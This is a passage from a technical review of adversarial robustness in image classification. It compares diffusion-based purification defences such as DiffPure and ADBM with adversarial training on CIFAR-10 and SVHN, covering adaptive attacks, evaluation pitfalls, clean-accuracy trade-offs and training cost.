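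$$\|\hat x(0)-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s, \qquad \gamma(t^*)=\int_0^{t^*}\tfrac12\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $\delta$ is the adversarial change, $C$ depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability, and $C_s$ depends on the network. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is a reason to add no more noise than necessary. However, the bound is never smaller than $\|\delta\|$, so it doesn't guarantee that the purifier removes anything.

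The noise also hides the perturbation less well than you would expect from comparing pixel levels. The longest permitted perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any single direction. The perturbation can therefore move the image about ten standard deviations in the direction the attacker chose, and anyone who knew the original image and that direction could easily detect it. DiffPure must rely on its denoising network to remove the perturbation, and an attacker can search for directions in which the network fails.

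### How better attacks lowered the score

The table follows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All five attacks average over the purifier's randomness to some extent.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 2022 | Ignores the purifier on the backward pass | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, 2022 | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Checkpointed attack, 2023 | Exact, but with too few steps or draws | 53.52% |
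| PGD, 2023 | Shorter reverse process as a stand-in | 51.13% |
| PGD, 2024 | Exact, 200 steps with 20 draws each | 45.83% |

Nie and colleagues ran the first two attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA assumes the purified image is close to the clean one, so it does not account for how the purifier responds to a change in its input. The BPDA figure is also for a smaller classifier than the 71.29% figure, but AutoAttack left 70.64% accuracy on that smaller classifier, so the better gradient explains nearly all of the difference between the BPDA and AutoAttack figures.

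Nie and colleagues computed that gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation that retraces the purifier's path and builds up the gradient along the way. This needs little memory, but the retraced path matches the original only if the solver's numerical errors are small. Later researchers judged the resulting attack flawed.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients using a shorter reverse process than the one the defence runs, which made it feasible to differentiate through the steps directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps, with 20 random draws at each step. Their gradient was still approximate because it came from the shorter process.

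*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined the strengths of the earlier attacks by using checkpointing to compute the exact gradient, as one of the 2023 attacks had done, and keeping the large number of steps and draws. The attack calls the denoising network 400,000 times per image (200 steps × 20 draws × 100 passes). Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit.

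Measured accuracy also depended heavily on whether the attack was PGD or AutoAttack. Against a version of DiffPure with five reverse steps, Li and colleagues measured 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with exact gradients and 20 draws. They suspect that the purifier's randomness disrupts AutoAttack's automatic step-size selection. A purifier's AutoAttack score can therefore overstate its robustness by about 20 points, even with exact gradients.

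### What randomness and long loops contributed

Nie and colleagues had also tried a deterministic reverse process, which adds no fresh noise while cleaning. Its accuracy under attack was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version, and they took the gap as a sign that randomness makes the defence more robust. Later results suggest that the gap mainly reflected the difficulty of attacking the random version. When Li and colleagues attacked both kinds of process, each with 100 reverse steps, most of the gap disappeared: accuracy was 45.83% for the random version and 41.21% for the deterministic one.

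The long reverse process also gave DiffPure little protection, though it made the defense hard to evaluate. Li and colleagues cut the process from 100 steps to one using the deterministic sampler, which can skip many steps at once. Accuracy under attack stayed between 41% and 42%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

Some later versions guide the reverse process towards the input image so that the output keeps more of the original content, but this can also preserve the adversarial change. Li and colleagues measured 22.07% for a guided version, about 20 points lower than for plain DiffPure.

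### Choosing which random draws to attack

Averaging gradients over many draws works best when one perturbation can fool most of them. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that for diffusion purifiers, there is often no such perturbation. If half the possible purifications call for a change in one direction and half for the opposite change, the gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress. The DiffHammer attack instead concentrates on the largest group of purifications that share a weakness.

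1. Purify the current attacked image ten times, with different random noise, and classify the results.
2. Estimate, for each purification, the probability that a shared perturbation could defeat it.
3. Average the classifier's gradients at the purified images, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Carry the average back through one representative purification instead of all ten, which saves most of the computation.

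On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this left DiffPure with 42.54% average accuracy, compared with 52.73% under ordinary PGD in the same experiments. The attack usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) had earlier tried to improve the attack by changing its loss. The classifier's gradient can vanish or explode before it reaches the input, so their attack is also designed to make the partly cleaned images deviate from their normal path during the reverse process. At half the usual budget, DiffPure's accuracy was 71.88% under this attack, compared with 82.81% under the adjoint attack.

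Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) doubt that either refinement is necessary. Their paper, *DiffBreak* (first released as *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*), reports errors in the existing code for exact gradients. For example, a common software library rounds the times at which it calls the denoising network, so the recomputed steps may not match the original ones. With these errors fixed, a standard attack with only ten steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation. DiffAttack and DiffHammer had no clear advantage over the standard attack once all three used the corrected gradients.

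Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the purifier fails. DiffPure should return something close to a real photograph, but only if its denoising network works as intended on attacked images. The network processes the image at every reverse step, so changing the input also changes the network's corrections. Kassis and colleagues rewrite the attacker's objective as an average over all possible reverse paths, and use this to show that an ordinary gradient attack already shifts these paths towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This fits the finding that exact gradients matter so much, although the theorem does not quantify how far an attack limited to 8/255 can shift the paths.

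### Retries and majority votes

An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly, for example to a login system, needs to beat a randomised defence only once. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a measure that counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right after each of ten random purifications. Kassis and colleagues use this measure too, but propose that the defender purify each image several times and take a majority vote.

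These measures can give very different results for the same image. If each purification attempt independently leads to an error 30% of the time, a single attempt is correct 70% of the time, all ten attempts are correct 2.8% of the time, and at least six of ten are correct 85% of the time.

The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang and colleagues ran the first two attacks, and Kassis and colleagues ran the others.

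| Attack | Average over purifications | Correct in all ten | Majority of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | – |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | – |
| BPDA | – | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | – | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | – | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The all-ten measure lowers accuracy even without an attack. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure's clean accuracy was 90.98% on average but 76.56% when all ten attempts had to be correct. The low figures in that column are therefore partly due to mistakes the purifier would make without an attack, so they are not directly comparable with the score of a deterministic network, which gives the same answer every time.

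Majority voting removes most of these accidental errors, but the defence's accuracy is still below 40% under either corrected attack. Voting helps when the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the purifications, but makes a wrong answer more likely when it succeeds on most of them. The guided version of DiffPure did worse, with 16.8% accuracy with majority voting under AutoAttack.

Kassis and colleagues then limited their changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel budget. This second attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes across many neighbouring pixels, which denoising is less likely to remove. It left DiffPure with 3.13% accuracy under a majority vote of 128 purifications and an adversarially trained network with 0.78%, so the result does not favour adversarial training. These figures also do not measure robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attack can change individual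 pixels by more than that.

### Training the purifier on adversarial images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has only ever seen clean images with random noise. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such a model to remove adversarial changes as well, and called the result the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM). An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the random noise $\eta$ in an image. ADBM learns to predict the noise plus a scaled copy of the adversarial change $\delta$, by minimising

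$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta,t}\Big\|\,\eta+\frac{\rho(t)}{\rho(t^*)^2}\,\delta-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $t^*$ is again the time at which cleaning begins, and $\rho(t)=\sqrt{1/\alpha(t)-1}$ is the ratio of noise to image at time $t$. The training input is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,\Big[x+\rho(t)\,\eta+\Big(\frac{\rho(t)}{\rho(t^*)}\Big)^{2}\delta\Big].$$

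At $t=t^*$, the factor in front of $\delta$ equals 1, so this is exactly the noisy attacked image. The factor shrinks to zero as $t$ does, so the network learns to remove the adversarial change gradually as it recovers the clean image.

Each update of the purifier involves a small attack:

1. Draw a time $t$ and noise $\eta$, and keep both fixed for the whole update.
2. Use three steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to find a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier fail on the cleaned image.
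3. Adjust the purifier to remove $\delta$ and $\eta$ together, without changing the classifier.

Fixing the randomness lets PGD find effective changes without averaging over many draws. When Li and colleagues redrew the time or the noise during the attack, or generated $\delta$ without the classifier, most of ADBM's advantage over DiffPure disappeared.

ADBM is better described as moving adversarial training from the classifier to the purifier than as a way to skip it. The classifier keeps its original weights, so by a narrow definition ADBM does avoid adversarial training. But the purifier goes through the same cycle of finding a harmful change and learning to resist it, and the combination $f(g(x))$ becomes more robust. Li and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and emphasise that the classifier stays fixed.

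That move may still be useful if one purifier can serve many classifiers. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one classifier and then tested it with two others. With a smaller network of the same type, accuracy under attack was 45.1%, compared with 45.3% for a purifier trained with that network. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, it was 28.9%, compared with 30.9%. With DiffPure, accuracy was 42.4% and 25.0% on the same two classifiers, so the transferred purifier did better both times, although neither combination was very robust.

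### CIFAR-10 and SVHN beside adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared both purifiers with adversarially trained networks on three kinds of attack. The $\ell_1$ attack had a budget of 12, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all values, and the $\ell_2$ attack had a budget of 1, twice the usual one. ADBM and the adversarially trained networks were trained against only $\ell_\infty$ changes. The researchers attacked the purifiers using PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws, and the other networks using AutoAttack.

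| Dataset and defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_1$ 12 | $\ell_2$ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images | 95.56% | 64.00% | 0.14% | 5.07% |
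| SVHN, two other adversarially trained networks | 93.00–94.46% | 52.65–52.70% | 0.04–0.16% | 3.27–6.76% |
| SVHN, DiffPure | 93.9% | 39.7% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SVHN, ADBM | 93.5% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 65.7% |

At the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best adversarially trained network is 23 points ahead of ADBM on CIFAR-10 and 16 points ahead on SVHN. On SVHN, even the two weaker networks beat ADBM by almost five points. Fine-tuning the purifier helps but doesn't close the gap.

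SVHN's simpler images do not seem to make purification more robust. DiffPure keeps slightly less accuracy on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and ADBM keeps about the same on both. A digit should be easier to restore by denoising than a frog, but it may also be easier for an attacker to push one digit towards another.

The purifiers do far better than $\ell_\infty$-trained models against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, because $\ell_\infty$ training protects poorly against other kinds of change. This is an advantage if a defender cannot predict the attack, though a developer who expects $\ell_2$ attacks can include them in training. The SVHN figures at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 are also somewhat suspect. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* reports that many SVHN images are only about that far from a plausible image of a different digit. If so, a perfect attack might reduce accuracy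 to much less than 65.7%.

ADBM looks much stronger on SVHN when the attacker cannot see gradients. Under Square, a random-search attack, it kept 93.32% accuracy, compared with 67.23% for the best adversarially trained network. Two other query attacks and a transfer attack also barely affected it. However, the transfer attack was not designed for the purifier, and nothing suggests that the query attacks averaged repeated queries to offset the randomness. ADBM's accuracy was only 47.9% under PGD, so adversarial examples exist for at least half of the images.

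ADBM also resembles the denoising front end of Boytsov and colleagues, which BPDA broke completely. Two results suggest that ADBM would hold up better: BPDA was much weaker than exact gradients against DiffPure, and PGD was more effective against ADBM than three other attacks in the $\ell_2$ setting. But the published tests of ADBM do not appear to include BPDA or the corrected gradients of Kassis and colleagues, so its 47.7% on CIFAR-10 may still fall.

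### Newer purifiers and incomplete attacks

Purifiers published since then usually come with an adaptive attack, but the attack often omits part of the defence. MimicDiffusion, a somewhat older design, is the clearest example. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the reverse process. Its original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, above the rough estimate of 90.46% for people. Kassis and colleagues point out that the guidance is computed from a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives. Standard software does not compute these by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the missing derivatives restored and 128 purifications per image, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when every attempt had to be correct.

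*Divide and Conquer* adds different amounts of noise to different parts of an image. It adds heavy noise to the regions that most strongly activate the classifier's layers, since adversarial changes there should do the most damage, and light noise to the other regions to preserve their content. The reverse process first rebuilds the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the image as context, and then cleans the whole image as usual.

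The test attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, but its gradients came from a surrogate for the reverse process, following Lee and Kim. On DiffPure, measured accuracy was about five points higher with a surrogate of this kind than with exact gradients. The rule that selects regions may inflate measured accuracy more. It compares each pixel's activation with a threshold, which masks the gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack cannot use the gradient to move the heavy noise away from the pixels it targets. An attack that replaces the threshold with a smooth approximation would be a better test.

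*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) smooths the image with an anti-aliasing step before passing it to the diffusion model. This step blocks gradients, so the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 computes them only through the diffusion part. If the attack still runs the smoothing step forwards, this amounts to BPDA with the identity function replacing that step in the backward pass. That may work reasonably well for mild smoothing, but an attack using a differentiable version of the filter would be more convincing.

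| Purifier | Did the original attack differentiate through the whole defence? |
|---|---|
| DiffPure | Approximately, with the adjoint method |
| MimicDiffusion | No, it left out the guidance |
| ADBM | Yes |
| *Divide and Conquer* | No, it used a surrogate reverse process |
| *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification* | No, it left out the anti-aliasing step |

New designs continue to appear, such as *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise used in purification. The re-evaluations by Li, Wang, Kassis and their colleagues do not cover it.

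### How much 512 images can show

Attacks on diffusion purifiers take so much computation that researchers rarely use the full test set. Nie and colleagues chose 512 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random, and Lee and Kim, Li and colleagues, and *Divide and Conquer* use the same number. Kassis and colleagues use 256. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

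$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For an accuracy near 46%, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 points with 512 images and 6.1 points with 256. With all 10,000 images, it would be one point.

The error bars in the papers can be much narrower than the sampling error. Nie and colleagues report 70.64% plus or minus 0.39, but the 0.39 covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same 512 images, which comes from randomness in the attack and the purifier. It doesn't account for the chance that those images are easier or harder than the rest. The standard error from sampling alone is about two points, five times as large.

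Small differences between purifiers are therefore hard to interpret. ADBM's lead over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is 5.5 points, while the margin of error for a difference between two independent samples of 512 images is about six points. Testing both on the same images makes the comparison more precise, and ADBM also led under all three norms on both datasets, so it is probably somewhat better. Kassis and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, where DiffHammer's 1.17-point advantage under majority voting came from three images.

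The comparison with adversarial training is more reliable. Adding the full 4.3 points to ADBM's 47.7% gives 52.0%, still below the 55.27% that adversarial training reaches on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images.

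## How much clean accuracy does pre-processing cost?

Pre-processing changes clean images as well as adversarial ones, so it usually lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so a pre-processing defence could still be attractive if it caused a smaller drop.

### Why cleaning removes useful detail

Suppose a transformation $g$ removed every permitted change from every possible image, so that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ whenever $\delta$ changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. Any image can be turned into any other in at most 32 such steps, and none of them would change the output of $g$. Every image would therefore produce the same output, so the classifier could only guess.

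A useful $g$ therefore has to remove some small changes and keep others, but it can't always separate the two. For example, fur whose brightness varies by eight levels looks much like an adversarial pattern of the same size.

This conflict is easy to quantify for noise. A perturbation of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.74 in every value, the perturbation moves the image by at most one standard deviation, which even an observer who knows exactly what to look for would struggle to detect. But a cat's ear that covers 5 by 5 pixels and differs from the background by 100 levels in each colour changes the image by a length of only 3.4. That is about two standard deviations, and the same observer would misjudge whether the ear was there about one time in six. DiffPure adds about a tenth as much noise and relies on its denoising network to remove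 the part of the perturbation that the noise doesn't mask.

A better denoiser can reduce the damage only up to a point. *LoRID* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, includes in its analysis the term

$$\mathrm{MMSE}\!\left(\frac{\alpha(t^*)}{1-\alpha(t^*)}\right),$$

the smallest average squared error that any denoiser could achieve at a given ratio of image to noise. More noise lowers the ratio and raises this error, so the cleaned image inevitably differs from the original.

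### What retraining recovers

Part of the loss in clean accuracy occurs because the classifier wasn't trained on transformed images. Retraining on them can fix this, but it can't restore details that the transformation has erased.

Stalder and colleagues did not test retraining directly, but two of their CIFAR-10 results suggest how much it helps. Their standard network scored 74.5% on clean images and 31.9% on images with Gaussian noise of about 44 pixel levels. A network trained with slightly stronger noise scored 68.5% with that noise added at test time. Accuracy on noisy images was therefore about 43 points below the standard network's clean score without retraining, and six points below it with retraining.

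Filtering can also make noisy images more like the ones a network was trained on. A network trained with the bilateral filter, but without noise, scored 60.3% on the same noisy images. A diffusion model goes further and returns an image close to an ordinary photograph, which is why DiffPure can work without retraining the classifier.

Retraining is less effective when the randomness is heavy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) points out that random perturbations make the training data harder to fit. Image size probably matters too, because an object in a larger photograph covers many more pixels and the network can average out more of the noise. Stalder and colleagues added noise of about 81 levels to a ten-class set of larger photographs, and the retrained network lost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy.

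### Strength against accuracy

Li and colleagues varied how much noise DiffPure adds on CIFAR-10. They used five reverse steps with the deterministic sampler and attacked each version at 8/255. The second column gives the noise level that corresponds to the forward steps under the standard schedule.

| Forward steps | Noise, in pixel levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
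| 110 | 48 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 52 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 57 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 61 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 66 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Over the whole range, DiffPure loses 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 6.9 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off seems to get worse as the noise increases. Between 130 and 150 steps, DiffPure loses 1.95 points of clean accuracy and gains only 1.17 points of robust accuracy. However, these last two differences amount to only ten and six of the 512 test images.

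The random sampler trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a similar rate. With 100 forward and 100 reverse steps, its clean accuracy was 90.49%, three points lower than the deterministic sampler's, and its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher. However, it needs many steps, and its clean accuracy fell to 68.75% with five reverse steps and 17.58% with one.

*Divide and Conquer* reports a coarser sweep of DiffPure on SVHN. At $t^*=0.3$ (300 forward steps), clean accuracy was 85.74% and robust accuracy was 45.12%. At $t^*=0.4$, they fell to 73.63% and 43.55%. Another setting, presumably with less noise, gave 92.57% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy eventually falls as noise increases because it can't exceed clean accuracy. In the paper's ImageNet results, robust accuracy also peaks at $t^*=0.3$, at 48.24%, compared with 40.63% at 0.2 and 41.67% at 0.4.

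SVHN seems to tolerate much more noise than CIFAR-10. If the SVHN model uses the standard schedule, $t^*=0.3$ means noise of about 157 levels, more than twice the highest level in the CIFAR-10 sweep. Yet clean accuracy is only about two points lower, which fits the idea that a digit's outline is enough to identify it.

The sweep also matters for comparisons between purifiers. On SVHN, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that its multi-step method has 15.35 points higher robust accuracy than DiffPure at $t^*=0.075$. The gain might be smaller if DiffPure used more noise.

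Stalder and colleagues also varied the strength of their noise and filter, but they measured the effect with FGSM, a one-step attack. Such a sweep can favour settings that merely mask the gradient. For example, increasing the number of filter passes at test time from 10 to 50 lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.04 points for each point of robust accuracy gained under EOT, compared with about 0.65 in DiffPure's sweep. A trade-off this favourable is a reason to suspect the attack.

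### What adversarial training costs

Bunzel designed VanillaBench to measure how much clean accuracy adversarial training costs. It covers 186 robust models from RobustBench and computes, for each model $m$,

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m,r)=a_m-r,$$

where $a_m$ is the model's clean accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of a standard model. The result depends on which standard model one chooses, so Bunzel uses several.

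The 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 87.49%. This is 12.01 points below the best standard model on the Papers with Code leaderboard (99.50%) and 11.41 points below the median model (98.90%). Both gaps include the effects of differences in architecture as well as adversarial training.

The average loss of 7.59 points quoted earlier comes from comparing each model with a standard model of the same or a closely related architecture. Individual losses range from 0.11 to 15.76 points. Bunzel had no standard score for the exact architecture of 55 of the 96 models and used the score of a related one. The average loss for the other 41 is 7.92 points.

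One of these substitutes probably makes the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. Many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, a large classifier, but VanillaBench lists it with the 95.34% score of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Li and colleagues report 97.02% for a standard WideResNet-70-16, about 1.7 points higher. The most robust $\ell_2$ model scores 95.51% on clean images, which is 0.17 points above the substitute score but 1.5 points below the one Li and colleagues report.

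The averages also include many older models. The ten most robust models average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best standard model. Recent adversarial training is therefore harder for pre-processing to beat than one would expect from the 7.59-point average.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The table compares the same defences against three baselines. The first two rows use WideResNet-70-16, and the last two use the small network from Stalder and colleagues. DiffPure is the original version with 100 reverse steps.

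| Defence | Clean accuracy | Against the same architecture | Against Bunzel's substitute | Against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | −3.77 | −2.09 | −6.25 |
| DiffPure | 90.49% | −6.53 | −4.85 | −9.01 |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes | 67.4% | −7.1 | – | −32.1 |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | −3.5 | – | −28.5 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows and the best standard model comes from a weak network, so comparing them is misleading. The study's own baseline of 74.5% isolates the effect of each defence better, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a good classifier would lose. A network that gets a quarter of clean images wrong may not be using the fine details that a filter removes, so a stronger network could lose more.

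The same-architecture column gives the fairest comparison, and in both pairs adversarial training loses less clean accuracy than pre-processing. DiffPure does better with five deterministic reverse steps, scoring 92.5%, a loss of 4.5 points. Adversarial training loses 3.77 points, a small difference given that DiffPure's score comes from only 512 images. Three other adversarially trained networks of the same architecture lost between 5.9 and 8.5 points, more than DiffPure loses with five steps.

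VanillaBench does not cover SVHN, but Li and colleagues provide a matched comparison. Their standard network scored 98.11% on clean images. The three adversarially trained networks lost 2.6, 3.7 and 5.1 points. Of the two purifiers, DiffPure lost 4.2 points and ADBM, which is trained on adversarial images, lost 4.6. As on CIFAR-10, purification reduced clean accuracy more than the best adversarial training did.

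### Clean points lost per robust point gained

A small clean loss is worthwhile only if the defence provides real robustness. One way to compare the two is to divide the clean points lost by the robust points gained:

$$R=\frac{\text{clean accuracy without the defence}-\text{clean accuracy with it}}{\text{robust accuracy with the defence}-\text{robust accuracy without it}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the standard WideResNet-70-16 scores 97.02% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Under the original AutoAttack evaluation, DiffPure kept 71.29%, so

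$$R=\frac{97.02-90.49}{71.29-0}=0.09.$$

It kept 45.83% under the later attack with exact gradients. The loss of clean accuracy is the same, so $R$ rises to 0.14. $R$ is about 0.15 for the experiments with DiffHammer, which left 42.54%, if the same loss of clean accuracy applies to them.

The table compares this with other defences for the same architecture. Li and colleagues ran all the tests except the one in the DiffPure row with the original attack. One row is for the method in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023), which replaces step-by-step denoising with an optimisation procedure intended to avoid the choice between too much noise and too little.

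| Defence | Clean points lost | Robust accuracy | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 3.77 | 70.72% | 0.05 |
| Three other adversarially trained networks | 5.92–8.48 | 64.26–66.18% | 0.09–0.13 |
| DiffPure, original attack | 6.53 | 71.29% | 0.09 |
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 6.53 | 45.83% | 0.14 |
| DiffPure, five deterministic steps, exact gradients | 4.5 | 42.2% | 0.11 |
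| DiffPure guided by the input image | 3.86 | 22.07% | 0.17 |
| Score-based optimisation | 5.61 | 13.28% | 0.42 |

Under the original attack, DiffPure seemed to offer a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than two of the four adversarially trained networks. When the attack uses exact gradients, the original version of DiffPure does worse than all four. The five-step version still compares well with two of them by this measure, but its robust accuracy is more than 20 points lower.

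The ratio can therefore mislead on its own. A defence that lost 0.05 points of clean accuracy and gained one point of robust accuracy would match the best entry in the table but be almost useless. Bunzel keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because any single score hides part of the trade-off.

High clean accuracy can be a sign that a purifier does very little. The guided version of DiffPure has 93.16% clean accuracy, almost the same as the best adversarially trained network, but is much less accurate under attack. *Divide and Conquer* compares ten purifiers under BPDA and EOT, and the two with the highest clean accuracy are the least robust. PixelDefend scores 95.00% on clean images and 9.00% under attack, and ME-Net scores 94.00% and 15.00%.

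Thermometer encoding without adversarial training is the extreme case. In the replication by Rakin and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points and raised accuracy under the original attack by 39.4 points, which gives an $R$ of 0.08. BPDA then reduced its robust accuracy to 0%, the same as for a standard network, so the 3.3-point loss brought no robust gain and $R$ has no finite value.

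## How much computation does skipping adversarial training save?

In adversarial training, an attack with $K$ steps takes $K$ forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update takes one more, so

$$\frac{\text{cost of an adversarial update}}{\text{cost of a standard update}}\approx K+1 .$$

With the usual ten attack steps, adversarial training takes a little less than eleven times as much computation as standard training, because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, while a weight update also needs them for every weight. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass to the image takes about one unit and a full backward pass about two, so a standard update takes about three. Stalder and colleagues follow the accounting of Bartoldson and colleagues and count 27 units for an adversarial update, which gives the factor of nine quoted earlier.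 The 27 units are probably 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the prediction on the clean image, and six for a weight update that uses both the clean and the attacked image.

### The case for skipping it

The factor of nine is per update, and the best networks also take many more updates to train. Stalder and colleagues list 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images each for the record network on CIFAR-10, or 500 million images in total. Some are presumably repeats, since Bartoldson and colleagues count 300 million unique synthetic images. Training took more than $10^{21}$ floating-point operations. An ordinary run of 200 epochs would show the same network 10 million images. Training the record network used 50 times as many images and nine times the computation for each, so it took about 450 times as much computation as standard training.

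Adversarial training takes a well-equipped group weeks. Stalder and colleagues trained a network roughly half the size of the record holder for about 20 days on eight GPUs.

The developer may also have to train the network again when the threat changes. For example, a network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes is poorly protected against $\ell_1$ changes. Covering both would require more training for each classifier. A purifier such as DiffPure needs no retraining for a new threat or a new classifier. Li and colleagues expect this to matter most for very large general-purpose models, where even ordinary training takes an enormous amount of computation.

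This is a good argument for someone using a classifier that another group trained, with few images to classify and no clear idea of the attack. But it counts the computation used to train the record network, and pre-processing has not come close to that network's robustness under a thorough attack. A fairer comparison would use the adversarial training that matches pre-processing's robustness with the least computation.

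### What the extra computation buys

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with computation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects $E'$. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly a billion times the computation behind the record.

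The study also found that, with good synthetic images, a developer with ten times the computation should make the network about 3.6 times larger and use about 2.7 times as many images. Earlier groups had not balanced network size and the number of images well. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when classifying images.

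Stalder and colleagues fitted a simpler line to leading results from earlier work. If $C$ is the number of training FLOPs, accuracy under AutoAttack is roughly

$$4.21\,\log_{10} C-14.98$$

per cent. The line gives 65.0% at $10^{19}$ FLOPs and 73.4% at $10^{21}$, so the last eight points take 99% of the computation.

A developer can therefore get most of the record model's robustness with a small fraction of the computation. Stalder and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4, a fairly small classifier, for 400 epochs with a million synthetic images. Training took about seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. The model scored 87.44% on clean images and 58.28% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 12 points higher than DiffPure's when DiffPure was attacked using exact gradients, but DiffPure's clean accuracy is about three points higher.

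Large robust networks also take more computation to run. Classifying one image takes 1.69 billion FLOPs with WideResNet-28-4 and 51.81 billion with WideResNet-82-12, which scored 71.41% under AutoAttack in Bartoldson and colleagues' version. Adversarial training adds no step at test time, but gaining the last 13 points of accuracy under attack takes about 30 times as much computation per image.

### Attacking a second network

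Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, describe a defence that is much faster to train than adversarial training and, they claim, more robust. It pre-processes each image with an adversarial attack on a small second network, $f_b$, which they train beforehand for the same task and then leave fixed.

1. Find the class $y_L$ that $f_b$ considers least likely for the image.
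2. Add random noise of up to 0.2 to every pixel value.
3. Take 13 PGD steps that make $f_b$ favour $y_L$, keeping every value within 0.2 of the original.
4. Give the result to the main classifier.

The main classifier is trained and tested on images processed this way. The change of 0.2 is 51 pixel levels, which is easy to see and more than six times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

This transformation has most of the features that obstruct a gradient attack. It starts at random, and each of its 13 steps uses a sign function and a projection, which have no useful derivatives. Its output is also far from its input, so the identity function is a poor approximation of it for BPDA to use.

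The distance between input and output depends on $f_b$. Under BPDA with the identity, the defence's accuracy was 30.6% with an untrained $f_b$, 62.9% after $f_b$ had 20 epochs of ordinary training, and 80.5% with an adversarially trained $f_b$. The best version therefore still needs adversarial training, though of a much smaller network.

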